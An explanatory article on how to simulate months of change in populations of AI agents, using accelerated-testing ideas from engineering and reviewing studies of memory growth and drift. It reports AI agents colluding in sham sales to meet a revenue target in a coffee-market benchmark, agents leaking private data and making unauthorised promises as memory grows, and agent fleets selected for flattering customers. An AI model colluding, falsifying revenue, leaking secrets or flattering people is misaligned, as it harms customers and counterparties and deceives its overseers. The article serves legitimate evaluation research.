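# Simulating slow change in populations of AI agents

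## What short simulations of AI agents leave out

In an agent simulation, several AI agents interact in an artificial environment, such as a village, a social network or an office. Researchers use these simulations to study things that don't show up when they test one agent alone, such as how news spreads through a group, whether agents settle on common rules, and whether they pick up each other's mistakes. Most simulations are short. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) describes existing ones as focusing mainly on short-term coordination and on exchanges between pairs of agents. But companies leave agents running for months, during which the agents and their surroundings change in ways that a run of a few hours doesn't capture.

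### How an agent simulation works

An AI agent is usually built around a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text. By itself, the model answers a prompt and stops. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes it as becoming an agent when developers embed it in a system with memory, planning, tools and a way to act. A program runs this system in a loop. It builds a prompt from the agent's role, its current surroundings and some of its stored memories, and the model replies with an action, such as a message to a neighbour. The program carries out the action, records the result and writes the next prompt. In a simulation, many of these loops share one environment, so one agent's actions appear in other agents' prompts.

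The best-known example is Smallville, a village of 25 agents that Park and colleagues at Stanford built for *Generative Agents* (2023). Each villager had a memory stream, a time-stamped list of what it had perceived. The stream soon grew too long for the model to read at once, so the program scored each memory for recency, importance (as rated by the model) and relevance to the current situation, and put only the highest-scoring ones in the prompt. Two or three times a day, the program also had the model draw general conclusions from recent memories and stored those as memories too. The researchers gave one villager, Isabella, the intention to throw a Valentine's Day party. Two simulated days later, 13 of the 25 agents knew about it, and five of the 12 she had invited came.

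### Wall-clock time, simulated time and steps

Researchers can measure the length of a run in three ways. Wall-clock time is how long the experiment takes to run, simulated time (such as "two simulated days") is how much time the experimenters say passes inside it, and the number of steps is how many times the program repeats its loop. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026), a study of simulated social networks with 1,024 agents, gives all three: 2,500 steps, about 75 simulated hours, and between 2 and 11 real hours on a single graphics processor.

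The 75 hours are calculated from the number of messages in a run. At each step ten agents became active, nine to read and one to post, and a run produced 2,500 messages. In existing data, users wrote an average of 24.3 messages per month, and at that rate 1,024 users need roughly 75 hours to write 2,500. If the data had shown people posting half as often, the same run would have counted as 150 hours, so simulated time of this kind is only as accurate as the posting rate used to calculate it.

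Other designs handle time differently. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test that places an agent in a simulated organisation, the agent's calls determine the simulated time, regardless of how fast the machine runs. The world changes only at scheduled instants, so the program can jump from one to the next, and long quiet stretches take little computation. *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* (2026) simulates a year at an IT company. In *SOCIOVERSE2*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had simulated households move around Chicago for 15 abstract steps that don't correspond to days or months.

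A year on the simulated clock is weak evidence of a year's worth of change, because how much changes depends on what the experimenters allow to change while the clock advances.

### Four processes that take months

Picture a retailer that puts several hundred customer-service agents to work and keeps them running for two years. (The retailer is invented, but the practices are ordinary ones.)

Short simulations leave out retraining on agent-generated data. Every few months, the developer trains a new version of the model on the agents' conversations, so each version learns partly from text that all the earlier versions wrote. A quirk of the first version may fade or grow as this repeats.

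Each agent accumulates memory between retrainings. Suppose an agent grants a refund outside the rules, the customer thanks it warmly, and the agent keeps a note of the exchange. Eight months later, that note may appear in a prompt and influence a decision, even though the model and its instructions haven't changed.

The retailer also runs several agent designs side by side, with different prompts, tools or underlying models. It drops the ones with poor customer ratings and copies the ones with good ratings. After a dozen rounds of this selection, the fleet may be excellent at earning good ratings, possibly because its agents flatter customers.

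Short simulations also leave out changes in the rules around the agents. For example, managers may raise the refund limit after a bad month. This is institutional adaptation, a change that somebody decided on. Managers may also require a human signature for large sums, but the staff later stop reading what they sign because the queue is too long. That lapse is drift, a gradual change that no single step makes obvious.

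These processes affect one another, because the conversations used for retraining come from agents whose designs survived, working under the rules that applied at the time. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) lists customer-service fleets among the systems that run continuously, and argues that tests lasting minutes to hours aren't built to reveal behaviour that compounds over weeks to months.

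### What stays fixed in a typical run

One version of ChatGPT controlled all 25 villagers throughout the Smallville simulation, and no villagers joined or left. The researchers had built the village by hand, down to the shops' closing time of about five.

These are sensible choices, because if everything changes at once, an experimenter can't tell what caused the outcome. But they also determine which slow processes can occur. Fixed model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) rule out retraining, a fixed set of agents rules out selection, and fixed outside rules prevent institutions from adapting. If Smallville ran for 180 days instead of two, the agents' memories would keep growing, but the other three processes would still be missing.

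Two days also cover only the beginning of memory growth. In Smallville, a memory's recency score falls by half a per cent for each simulated hour since the program last retrieved it. An untouched memory still has about 79 per cent of its original score after two days, but less than 3 per cent after thirty, before the program rescales the scores against one another. So the run couldn't show how villagers behave once most of their memories have become harder to retrieve. It did show some early changes in behaviour. Villagers who learned of a bar began to go there for lunch, though the researchers had meant it as an evening meeting place, and Isabella heard so many suggestions for her party that she ended up saying she was very interested in literature. Some designs rule out even this much. In *SOCIOVERSE2*, an agent's memory covers only its last eight steps by default, however long the run.

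Some simulations do let agents change their rules. In *Project Sid* (2024), the company Altera placed agents in the video game Minecraft under a simple tax law and let them vote on amendments. With anti-tax campaigners among them, the agents voted the rate down, and payments fell from 20 per cent of what they owned to 9 per cent. When the experimenters froze the law, payments stayed level. The rules changed within a twenty-minute run, but the experimenters had supplied the voting procedure and the campaigners and had chosen when the amendment would happen. The result therefore shows how agents respond to a new rule, but shows little about how rules erode when nobody schedules a change. *Emergence World* goes further, with votes that can create or delete agents. Such designs remain unusual. In *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field and found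 that researchers rarely model institutional breakdown or cultural drift, and that those who do mostly keep to a narrow set of rules.

### Why runs are short

Mostly it's money. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSchool*, a simulated school, write the budget of a simulation as

B ≈ N · H · (1/Δt) · c_step

N is the number of active agents, H is the simulated time the run should cover, Δt is the simulated time per step, and c_step is the average compute an agent uses per step. Since the terms multiply, a simulation with ten times as many agents that covers ten times as much simulated time needs a hundred times as much compute.

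Simulating 1,000 agents for 180 days, with a step every ten simulated minutes, takes 144 steps a day, or 25,920 in all. If each agent makes one model call per step, the run needs about 26 million calls and costs about 260,000 dollars at one cent a call. An experiment needs more than one run, and five repeats under each of two conditions would cost about 2.6 million dollars. The one-cent price is an assumption, and a small model may be far cheaper. But one call per step is a modest estimate, since Smallville's agents needed extra calls to rate their memories and reflect on them.

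The Chicago run in *SOCIOVERSE2* is large by current standards, with 19,235 agents, and it took about 275,000 calls, roughly a hundredth of the number in the illustration. It needed so few because it ran for only 15 steps and because households of the same type in the same district shared a call. *GenWorld* (2026) goes further. Its city of 200,000 residents, each making a decision every 15 minutes, would need about 19 million calls per simulated day, so it replaces them with lookups in a precompiled table, which take about a microsecond each. The table works well for daily traffic, but both methods are poorly suited to slow change, because a finished table can't include a habit that first appears in the fourth month, and households that share a call have less chance to diverge through their own experience.

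The other obvious way to cut the cost is to lengthen each step, and going from ten minutes to a day cuts it by a factor of 144. *Too Human to Model* (2025) explains why this is a problem for language-model agents. In older simulations, where agents follow simple formulas, a step can represent a month or a year without trouble. Language-model agents hold conversations, which take seconds or minutes. If two agents talk once per simulated year, one short exchange has to represent a whole year of contact between them. Simulating all their conversations brings the cost back up and produces a lot of mostly trivial text.

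Waiting time is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. *EMIP* (2026), another Minecraft platform, lets researchers speed up the game world, but they still have to wait for the models to respond, and steps have to run in order. Even so, if all 1,000 agents in the illustration respond in parallel and each step takes ten seconds, the 180 simulated days take three real days. The runs on two early platforms covered far less simulated time, between about one and twelve days.

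| Run | Agents | Simulated time | Wall-clock time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville, in *Generative Agents* | 25 | 2 days | several days |
| *Project Sid*, personal relationships | 50 | 12 days | just over 4 hours |
| *Project Sid*, division of labour | 30 | about 1 day | 20 minutes |
| *Project Sid*, taxation | 29 | about 1 day | 20 minutes |

Simulating two days in Smallville cost thousands of dollars. Altera's game server couldn't keep up with more than 1,000 agents, and some of them became sporadically unresponsive. In a run with 500 agents, some of them priests of a parody religion, the number of converts was still rising after two hours, so even this fairly quick process hadn't finished.

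Long runs also tend to go wrong. *Project Sid* gives the example of an agent that, when asked, claims to be eating a bagel it doesn't have. The claim enters its later prompts, the agent concludes that it needs no food, and other agents may pick up the error in conversation. *Coupling Macro Dynamics and Micro States for Long-Horizon Social Simulation* (2026) finds that most current simulators have difficulty retaining the information that decisions depend on, which makes their behaviour unstable over time. A study of drift should include such memory failures if the deployed agents use the same memory system, but otherwise a long run may mainly measure how the simulator degrades.

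Running AI agents will probably keep getting cheaper, and somebody will run 1,000 of them for 180 simulated days. But if the models' weights are frozen, the simulation will still leave out retraining. Researchers could instead speed up the slow process itself by retraining a model ten times in a week, giving an agent six months of notes at the start, or replacing the worst performers every hour. When can such a short experiment represent a long process?

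## Deciding whether a slow process can be speeded up

Manufacturers have long had to predict from short tests how long a product will last. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a communications satellite whose builders have eight months to test components that must then work for 10 or 15 years. Engineers usually handle this with an accelerated test, in which they run the component hotter, harder or more often than its users will, and calculate from the results how long it would last in normal use. They have spent decades working out when that calculation can be trusted, and much of what they learned also applies to AI agents.

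To decide whether a slow process can be speeded up in an agent simulation, the designer first names the process and identifies what sets its pace. The designer then checks whether that pace can be increased without changing how the process works, and lists everything else that would have to speed up with it.

### Naming the process and finding its clock

"The agents get worse over time" is too vague a description to show how to speed the process up, because each possible cause needs a different experiment. Suppose the retailer's customer-service agents grant more and more refunds outside the rules. They may have collected notes about grateful customers, or retraining may have strengthened an old habit. The retailer may have kept copying the agents with the best ratings, or managers may have stopped checking.

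A process's driving clock is the unit that has to accumulate for the process to advance. One way to find it is to imagine stopping one thing at a time. If the retailer closed its chat service for a month, the agents would store no new notes, so memory grows with the number of interactions rather than the date. If the developer skipped a retraining, the model would stay the same however many conversations the agents had.

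| Process | Driving clock | How to run it faster | What has to keep pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on agent-written data | Retraining rounds | Retrain after hours instead of months | The amount of new data per round, and the share that people wrote |
| Memory growth | Stored interactions, plus calendar time if memories fade | Leave out the gaps between interactions, or load months of notes at the start | Time stamps, deletions and audits |
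| Selection among agent designs | Rounds of replacement | Score and replace agents more often | The number of ratings behind each score, and the supply of new designs |
| Institutional change | Decisions for formal rules, often unknown for habits | Hold reviews more often | The incidents and evidence that reach each review |

Some processes depend on both the number of events and the amount of time that passes. In Smallville, for instance, a memory's recency score fell with simulated time. If a designer pushed thirty days of conversations through such an agent in one simulated day, the oldest memories would keep about 89 per cent of their recency instead of less than 3 per cent. The agent would have a month's worth of memories but would have forgotten almost none of what it normally would in that time. The program can easily correct this by giving each memory the date it represents.

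Habits are harder to speed up because it may not be clear what drives them. The retailer's staff eventually stop reading what they sign, but this could depend on the number of signatures, the weeks of long queues, or the number of times in a row that nothing went wrong. Using simulated staff would remove the wait, but the result would then depend on how well they imitate human responses. If nobody knows what drives the habit, it can't be speeded up yet, and the first experiment should try to find out.

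Speeding up a process can change it, even when the experimenter understands what sets its pace. Suppose a retailer replaces its worst-rated agent design every month, and each design collects 10,000 customer ratings in that time. If 80 per cent of customers are satisfied, chance moves a design's score by about 0.4 percentage points. If an experimenter replaces designs hourly with the same traffic, each design gets only about 14 ratings and chance moves its score by about 11 points, so the choice of which design to replace is close to random.

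### What licenses an acceleration factor

The acceleration factor is the number of units of time in deployment that one unit in the experiment stands for. The classic way to calculate one comes from chemistry. Many components fail because of slow chemical reactions, and in the late 1800s Svante Arrhenius found a formula for how reactions speed up with heat. It gives the factor

AF = exp[(Ea/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_stress)]

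T_use is the temperature in service and T_stress is the temperature in the test, both in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273.15). k is Boltzmann's constant, 0.00008617 electronvolts per kelvin. Ea is the activation energy, roughly the energy a reaction needs to start, which differs between failure mechanisms.

Suppose a component with an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts runs at 55 °C in service and at 125 °C in the test, or 328.15 and 398.15 kelvin. Ea/k is about 8,120, and the difference between 1/328.15 and 1/398.15 is about 0.000536. Their product is about 4.35, and e to that power is about 78. So 1,000 hours of testing are equivalent to about 78,000 hours in service, or nearly nine years.

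Estimating how soon failures will occur at one temperature from a test at a higher temperature assumes that a known law connects temperature to the speed of the reaction, and that the same mechanism causes the failures at both temperatures. A guide from the standards body ASTM calls the second assumption crucial to the estimate's validity.

That assumption sometimes fails. Escobar and Meeker describe a test in which engineers took electromagnet insulation intended for use at 50 kilovolts per millimetre and ran it at five higher levels. At the four lower levels, lifetimes fell along a neat line. At the highest, 361 kilovolts per millimetre, the insulation failed in a new way, probably because heat built up, and the analysts had to leave those results out. In a test of light-emitting diodes, engineers at first kept the results from the harshest condition and got physically impossible estimates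 of service life.

The factor can be badly wrong even when both assumptions hold. In the example above, an activation energy of 0.6 gives a factor of 42, and one of 0.8 gives about 145. Escobar and Meeker report that engineers could only place the activation energy for a real adhesive-bonded part between 0.4 and 0.6, so the factor was between 13 and 46. They also quote R. A. Evans, who considered factors of 10 reasonable and much larger ones mostly "figments of the imagination", a standard that makes the textbook factor of 78 suspicious.

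Each acceleration factor also applies to only one mechanism. If two reactions wear out the same part and heat speeds up one more than the other, no single number converts test time into service time. This problem is severe for an agent fleet with four slow processes.

### Agents have no Arrhenius law, but some have something better

An agent simulation can't justify a speed-up the way tests that raise the temperature do, because agents have no activation energy. There is no established formula for how many months of ordinary customer service equal one day of hostile customers, and a factor measured on one model might not apply to its successor.

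A simulation of AI agents can borrow a rule from engineering that is simpler than a law of chemistry. A bearing in a washing machine lasts about 12 years at 8 loads a week. At 112 loads a week, 14 times as many, it lasts about 10 months. To work this out, the engineer only has to assume that the bearing survives the same number of loads at either pace, which engineers call reciprocity. The assumption fails for a toaster that has no time to cool between slices.

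Reciprocity holds exactly for part of an agent. A language model with frozen weights computes its reply from the prompt, apart from some random sampling. If the same prompts arrive in the same order, it makes no difference whether an hour or a second passes between them. This is a stronger justification for speeding up a process than engineers usually have, but it applies only to the parts of the system that never use the date and always wait for the previous step to finish.

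The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Product Accelerated Testing* (2023), which reproduces an international standard, lists as a danger of fast testing that a software sequence may not finish before the next signal. The same can happen with an agent that issues refunds. In deployment, each payment may finish hours before the customer's next complaint, but in a compressed run the complaint may arrive while the payment is still pending, and the agent may pay twice. That error would be weak evidence of how the deployed fleet behaves.

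The direction of the error isn't always obvious. Some copying-machine parts survive more copies when the machine prints faster. For such cases engineers often replace the simple ratio with a power of it:

AF = (test rate / normal rate)^p

Testing at two or more rates gives an estimate of p. If p is 1, reciprocity holds. If p is 0.8, a run at 30 times the normal rate represents only about 15 times as much ageing. An agent designer could do a similar test by running 3,000 conversations at two speeds and comparing how far behaviour has moved. Different results at the two speeds would be enough to reject the simple conversion, though matching results wouldn't prove that behaviour would move the same distance at deployment speed.

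It also matters how events are spaced. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Temporal Realism in City-Scale Crisis Response Simulation using LLM Agents*, studied 6.6 million records of volunteering in Shenzhen. They measured burstiness as

B = (σ − m)/(σ + m)

where m is the average gap between a person's activities and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. B is −1 for a perfectly regular rhythm, about 0 for random timing, and closer to 1 for bursts of activity with long silences between them. About two thirds of the active volunteers were bursty, with a typical value of about 0.65. In an ordinary simulation, where agents took turns on a shared schedule, the median was −0.14 and no agent was bursty. The researchers then added a separate component, fitted to the records, that decided when each agent acted and left the language model to decide what to do. The median rose to about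 0.37.

A designer who compresses a year of traffic into evenly spaced steps can therefore keep every event and still lose the bursts. Those bursts could decide the outcome for the retailer's staff, who may start to sign without reading if 900 complaints arrive in one weekend. The same number spread over a month might never create a queue.

### When one conversation stands for a year

The pace of conversation causes a different problem when researchers simulate people. *Too Human to Model* explores this problem through a thought experiment in which a modeller uses language-model agents to rebuild the Bass model, a standard model of how new products spread.

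In a common version of the original, each step is a year. In each step, an agent may adopt the product because of advertising, with a small probability p, or because of its neighbours, with probability q times the share of them who already have it. With p at 0.01, q at 0.15 and four adopters among ten neighbours, the chance of adopting is about 7 per cent a year. Because p and q are set per year, a modeller who prefers monthly steps can use simple arithmetic to convert that to about 0.6 per cent a month.

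Now the modeller replaces the formula with two characters, Novy, who loves new technology, and Stony, who distrusts it, and has them hold one short conversation per simulated year. They may drift off topic, so the modeller limits the number of turns and tells them to discuss the product. These instructions partly script the decision that the simulation was supposed to produce. Stony also has to stay in character while changing as much as a cautious person might in a year, but he may refuse forever or give in after a single anecdote.

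This is the temporal resolution mismatch, and a better language model wouldn't remove it. Nothing in a conversation corresponds to p or q, so the modeller has no number to convert when the step changes from a month to a year. The modeller can only relabel the step, which makes the simulation's acceleration factor arbitrary.

The retailer's fleet can mostly avoid this mismatch because its agents work through short conversations. If each simulated chat stands for one real chat, the designer can leave out the hours between chats, and no chat has to represent a year. *Too Human to Model* reaches a compatible conclusion, that language-model agents suit settings in which interactions unfold in natural time. But simulating 180 days for a hundred agents, each with 40 chats a day, takes 720,000 chats. If the designer saves money by letting one chat stand for fifty, the mismatch returns.

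### Ninety days of coffee trading

A simulated calendar can be accurate for some processes but meaningless for others. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) models a small coffee market in which six AI agents run two farms, two roasters and two retailers for 90 simulated days. The working day lasts from 09:00 to 19:00, and each command to the market takes 30 simulated minutes, so an agent can issue at most 20 a day, or 1,800 over the run. Writing notes or scripts takes no simulated time. Overnight, the program sells coffee to consumers and writes off expired stock.

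The 90 days are meaningful for trade. Roasted beans keep for 21 days and green beans for 60. Invoices normally fall due after 30 days, and a shop that keeps a product in stock gradually gains regular customers. All of this follows the simulated calendar, and a firm that plans badly in the first month can run out of cash in the third.

The agents' memories also grow, but with the number of commands. Each agent keeps its full history until it fills 85 per cent of a million-token budget (a token is a short piece of text). The model then summarises the history and continues from the summary. But the model that runs a firm has the same weights on day 90 as on day 1, nobody replaces the managers, even weak ones, and the trading rules don't change.

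If each command took an hour of simulated time instead of 30 minutes, the same 1,800 commands would cover 180 days. More beans would spoil and more invoices would fall due, but the agents would gain no more experience and would still go through no retraining rounds.

Outside the simulation, models changed quickly. An earlier version of *CoffeeBench* (2026), posted in June, reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to choose repeatedly to do nothing, even though its plans made sense. By November the researchers were testing Claude Haiku 5.5 and seven other models. A real roaster that kept up with new releases would probably have replaced the model managing it at least once in those five months, and the new model would have had to work from its predecessor's notes.

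The researchers designed the benchmark to compare models, so it makes sense to hold the models fixed. But adding turnover would be affordable, because a 90-day run costs 124 dollars on average. An experimenter could replace the model behind one firm every 30 days and pass on its files to the new model. This would test only two replacements, after days 30 and 60, even though the run covered 90 days.

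### Keeping the ratios between clocks

Speeding up one clock changes its pace relative to all the others. Suppose an agent stores 3 bad notes a day, such as records of refunds it shouldn't have granted, and a monthly audit removes 80 per cent of the bad notes it holds. Before the first audit there are 90. The audit leaves 18, and a month later there are 108. The peaks approach a level P at which a month's additions replace exactly what the audit removes:

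P = 0.2P + 90, so P = 112.5

The stock therefore never rises above about 113, and it falls to about 23 after each audit.

An experimenter compresses 180 days of traffic into six days, at 30 times the normal rate, but leaves the audits on their monthly schedule. The experiment ends before the first audit, with 540 bad notes in the agent's memory. Every conversation may be realistic, but the number of bad notes is nearly five times too high. To keep the normal ratio of traffic to audits, the experimenter has to run an audit every day.

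It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake. If the experimenter speeds up the audits 30 times but the traffic only 10 times, 30 bad notes arrive between audits and the stock levels off near 38. The fleet then looks about three times cleaner than it would be in deployment.

The ratio of audits to traffic can decide whether a problem stays under control. Suppose an agent that reads a bad note is more likely to write another, and the number of bad notes doubles every month. A monthly audit that removes 80 per cent of them leaves 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 times as many as the previous audit left, so they die out. If the compressed run has one audit for every three months of traffic, the number grows eightfold between audits, and each audit leaves 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 times as many as the one before. The bad notes then increase without limit in the simulation, although the same fleet would be stable in deployment.

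Combining the shortcuts from the end of the last section causes this problem. Suppose the retailer's developer retrains the model every three months and the retailer replaces its worst agents every month. An experiment that retrains the model ten times in a week covers two and a half years of retraining, an acceleration factor of 130. If it also replaces agents every hour, it covers 14 years of replacement in the same week, a factor of about 730. The experiment then has about 17 rounds of replacement for each retraining, compared with three in deployment, so any result about how retraining and selection affect each other would not apply to the retailer.

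A designer doesn't have to speed up every process by the same factor. A law that comes up for review every five years can stay fixed in a simulation of six months. A very quick process, such as a message that arrives in a second instead of a tenth of a second, can often keep its original speed, because it settles long before anything slow has changed. Equations that separate fast from slow variables rely on the same fact. The processes that need equal acceleration factors are those that repeat several times during the period of interest and act on the same quantity. Audits, deletions, human checks and the arrival of new human-written data usually meet both conditions.

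### Compression and stress

An "accelerated" test can involve compression or stress. Compression puts the agents through the same events in less time. Stress gives them more events, or harsher ones, than they would meet in deployment. For example, replacing the worst agent every hour instead of every month is compression, as long as each score is still based on a month's worth of ratings. Replacing the worst half of the fleet, when the retailer would replace one agent in twenty, is stress.

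The standard from the Bureau of Indian Standards describes two forms of time compression. Engineers can leave out the time when nothing damaging happens, so a machine that normally runs 8 hours a day runs for 24 and ages three times as fast. They can also repeat an event, such as switching on and off, more often than a user would.

The standard uses a snow plough to show what a shortened test can miss. The plough works for two hours at a time, four times a month, three months a year. Ten years of use add up to 240 hours, which a test can cover in ten days. But over those ten years the plough also spends about 20,000 hours in extreme cold, which makes materials brittle, and about 6,000 hours in great heat, which ages plastic and glue. The short test leaves out this exposure to cold and heat, and a rusty plough may also respond differently to vibration.

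Model weights don't deteriorate while an agent is idle, so leaving out its idle hours is safer than leaving out those of a tool that can rust. The risk is that the agent's surroundings change during those hours, as prices move, help pages go out of date and experienced staff leave. A compressed run has to include these changes at the right points in the sequence of conversations, or the simulated company will stay the same for six months.

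If the clocks keep their ratios and the mechanism doesn't depend on speed, compression can support a numerical estimate, such as "about 113 bad notes at the peak". Stress generally can't, but it can reveal a weakness and show whether a repair removes it under the same pressure.

The coffee market shows the difference. Sugiura and colleagues saw no misconduct in the 90-day runs, where agents were only trying to earn as much as possible. They then ran 30-day simulations in which both roasters had to reach 20,000 dollars in revenue or lose their role. No model had reached that much in 30 days without a target. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran one roaster and proposed sham sales, in which the two rivals would sell each other the same goods at absurd prices so that both could book revenue. When a second copy of GPT-6 Astra ran the rival, the firms made such trades in all three runs. In one run they exchanged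 30 kilograms of coffee at 1,000 dollars a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused in all three of its runs.

This is good evidence that some pairs of agents will collude under a hard target. It gives no rate for ordinary trading, because nobody knows how many days without a target equal one day with it. Three runs are also very few. Even if an agent colluded in 60 per cent of runs, there would be about a 6 per cent chance of three runs without collusion. The pressure was still useful. When the researchers added one sentence to the prompt, either a warning about audits or a ban on fraud, the trades at inflated prices disappeared.

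Engineers also use their harshest tests to search for weak points, and then ask whether each failure could happen in normal use. Skipping that question can waste money, as in a case Escobar and Meeker mention, where the fault being removed could only be produced by extreme stress. Revenue targets, at least, are common in real companies, so the sham sales pass this check more easily than a failure that needs, say, a thousand angry customers in an hour.

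An experimenter who wants to estimate the ordinary rate of misconduct from runs under stress has to test several levels of stress and extrapolate down to the ordinary one. In the coffee market, that might mean targets of 12,000, 15,000 and 20,000 dollars, with dozens of runs at each. The estimate would still depend on how the misconduct rate changes with the target below the lowest one tested, where misconduct is rare and runs provide little information.

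### Questions for a reviewer

1. **Which process does the study speed up?** "Long-term behaviour" is too broad. "The growth of bad notes in memory" is specific enough to check.
2. **What is the driving clock, and how often did it tick?** The answer should be a count, such as ten retraining rounds or 16,200 conversations. A number of simulated days isn't enough.
3. **How often does that clock tick in deployment?** Any error in this figure goes straight into the acceleration factor, so the study should give its source.
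4. **Why would the process work the same way at the higher speed?** A good answer is that no part of the system depends on the date or on unfinished work. Matching results at two speeds also help. Evans's point about accelerated tests applies here as well: being "the only game in town" doesn't justify a method.
5. **Which other clocks affect the same quantity?** Each needs its own acceleration factor, and the factors should be equal unless the study explains why a difference is harmless.
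6. **Did the run keep the bursts and the quiet periods?** If queues, surprise or fatigue could matter, evenly spaced events need a defence.
7. **Does one exchange stand for many?** If so, the study should say how much one exchange is supposed to change an agent, and what that figure rests on.
8. **Did the researchers add pressure?** If they did, the conclusion should be about what can go wrong, and any claim about how often or how soon needs results at several levels of pressure.
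9. **What happens to the conclusion if the acceleration factor is half or twice the stated value?** A finding that bad notes level off may survive this. A finding that they pass a danger line in month five probably won't.

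## Replaying months of accumulated memory

Memory growth is the easiest of the four slow processes to speed up, because it depends mostly on the number of stored interactions rather than on elapsed time. An experimenter can run six months of emails through an agent in an afternoon and give it much the same memory as a deployed agent would have. Working out how that memory affects the agent's behaviour is harder, because the emails also change over the six months in ways unrelated to memory.

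### How memory grows and changes

An agent's long-term memory is stored in a database or files, and the program copies selected entries into the context, the limited amount of text that the model reads at each call. Smallville only added entries to long-term memory, while newer systems also rewrite them. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists four basic operations (adding, updating, deleting and retrieving an entry), and some systems let the model choose among them. Many programs also replace groups of old entries with a summary.

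Over a year or more, new memory entries replace many of the old ones. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) follows 40 invented people through 35 conversations each, spread over about 17 simulated months. The conversations produced 18,936 memory entries, and newer entries replaced 5,780 of them, nearly a third. Some facts that change often, such as a person's work schedule, went through dozens of versions. Replaying the conversations through the agent's own memory program produces these replacements automatically, whereas an experimenter who writes six months of notes by hand and loads them at the start would probably leave most of them out.

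Summaries lose detail, and a program that summarises its own summaries can gradually change a fact. Lam and colleagues give an invented example of a user who likes "mild spicy food". One summary shortens this to "likes spicy food", a later one changes it to "loves very spicy food", and the agent ends up suggesting ghost pepper wings. This kind of drift is hard to notice because each version is a plausible paraphrase of the one before.

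### The Enron mailbox

The obvious way to study memory growth is to run an agent for a long time and count its mistakes. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried this with 1,867 emails, dated January 2000 to August 2001, from a mailbox at Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001. The agent answered the emails in order, and a second model judged whether each reply was unsafe, for example because it leaked private information or made a promise the agent had no authority to make.

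The agent's violations rose over the months, but so did those of an agent with no memory. Enron was heading for collapse, so people were sending more emails about more sensitive matters. The agent with memory did commit more violations than the one without. But its rise over time combined the effect of memory with the effect of the changing emails, so the rise alone isn't good evidence that a growing memory makes an agent less safe.

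The retailer from the earlier sections would have the same problem. If its agents broke more rules in December than in July, the cause could be five months of accumulated notes or the Christmas rush.

### Freezing the memory and repeating the questions

Al-Tawaha and colleagues solved this with a trigger-probe protocol, which keeps the test questions the same while the memory grows:

1. Reset the agent and replay the first n interactions, so that its memory program stores, summarises and overwrites as usual.
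2. Freeze the result. This is a memory snapshot, and the agent can read it but not change it.
3. Put a fixed set of messages, the probes, to the agent. Nothing from the probes enters the memory, so one probe can't influence the next.
4. Put the same probes to the same model, with the same settings but no memory.
5. Count a violation as memory-induced only if the reply with memory is unsafe, the reply without memory is safe, and the unsafe content matches something the program retrieved.
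6. Repeat with a larger n.

The result is a curve, q(n), that gives the share of probes that lead to a memory-induced violation after n interactions. The agent answers the same probes at n = 200 and at n = 1,800, so an increase in sensitive emails can no longer make the test harder.

A smaller version of the Enron problem remains under this protocol. A later snapshot of that mailbox holds more emails and a larger share of sensitive ones, so q(n) may rise partly because of what the agent stored, not just how much. An experimenter could check this by building snapshots of equal size from different periods and running the same probes on each.

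### What happened as memory grew

The researchers used the protocol on Enron mailboxes and on two synthetic streams of about 4,000 interactions each, one from a medical practice and one from a university registrar's office. They compared eight memory designs, including the one from Smallville, using 40 probes at checkpoints 200 interactions apart.

The violation rate usually rose with n, but the size of the increase varied widely between designs. On the synthetic streams, designs that search widely through old entries reached rates of about 0.3 to 0.5, or 12 to 20 of the 40 probes. The rate for short-term memory, which keeps only recent interactions, stayed flat, mostly between 0.1 and 0.2. Rates on the Enron mailboxes were lower, but the trend and the ranking of the designs were similar.

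Wide search is risky because a question about one person can bring up a similar entry about someone else. Summaries can make this worse by merging entries. In one case, an agent had stored two emails about severance payments, one for £15,000 and the other for £25,000. The program summarised them as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in neither email.

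These rates don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. The researchers chose some of the probes because at least one memory design had failed on them in a pilot run. A random set of probes produced lower failure rates but the same upward trend.

The judge also raised many false alarms. A human annotator checked 855 pairs of replies and confirmed only 81 of the 161 violations that the judging procedure had attributed to memory, so the true rates may be around half the reported ones. The annotator confirmed fewer than a third of the violations for the registrar's office.

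Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors inflate the rate equally at every checkpoint and so can't create a trend. Their own audit gives some reason to doubt this. The judge wrongly flagged about 17 per cent of the safe replies written with memory, but only about 5 per cent of those written without it. If memory makes false alarms more likely, a larger memory may make them more likely still.

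Another experiment uses a text search instead of a judge. It runs on OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms where an agent works on the user's own computer and keeps its memory in plain text files. The researchers planted passwords and keys with unique values, so a program could detect a leak by searching for the exact text. They then added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless conversations between developers to the memory and gave the agent 20 routine tasks. Leaks became more common as the memory grew in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent warned about the problem. GPT-5.4's leak rate reached 0.10 on OpenClaw but 0.30 on SecLaw, so a result from one platform may not carry over to another.

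This is better evidence of an upward trend, although it covers much less memory than months of use would produce. The 20,000 tokens are roughly 15,000 words, which a busy agent could accumulate in a few days. It is also unclear whether the length of the added text or its subject caused the leaks, because the conversations dealt with configurations and services, much like the tasks. Adding the same amount of text on an unrelated subject, such as gardening, would help separate the two.

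### Why replay works, and where it stops working

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested whether the order of the interactions matters by shuffling them, first in blocks of 50 and then individually. In both cases the violation rate still generally rose as memory grew. The main exception was MemTree, which sorts its entries into a tree. Its rate dropped substantially under the full shuffle.

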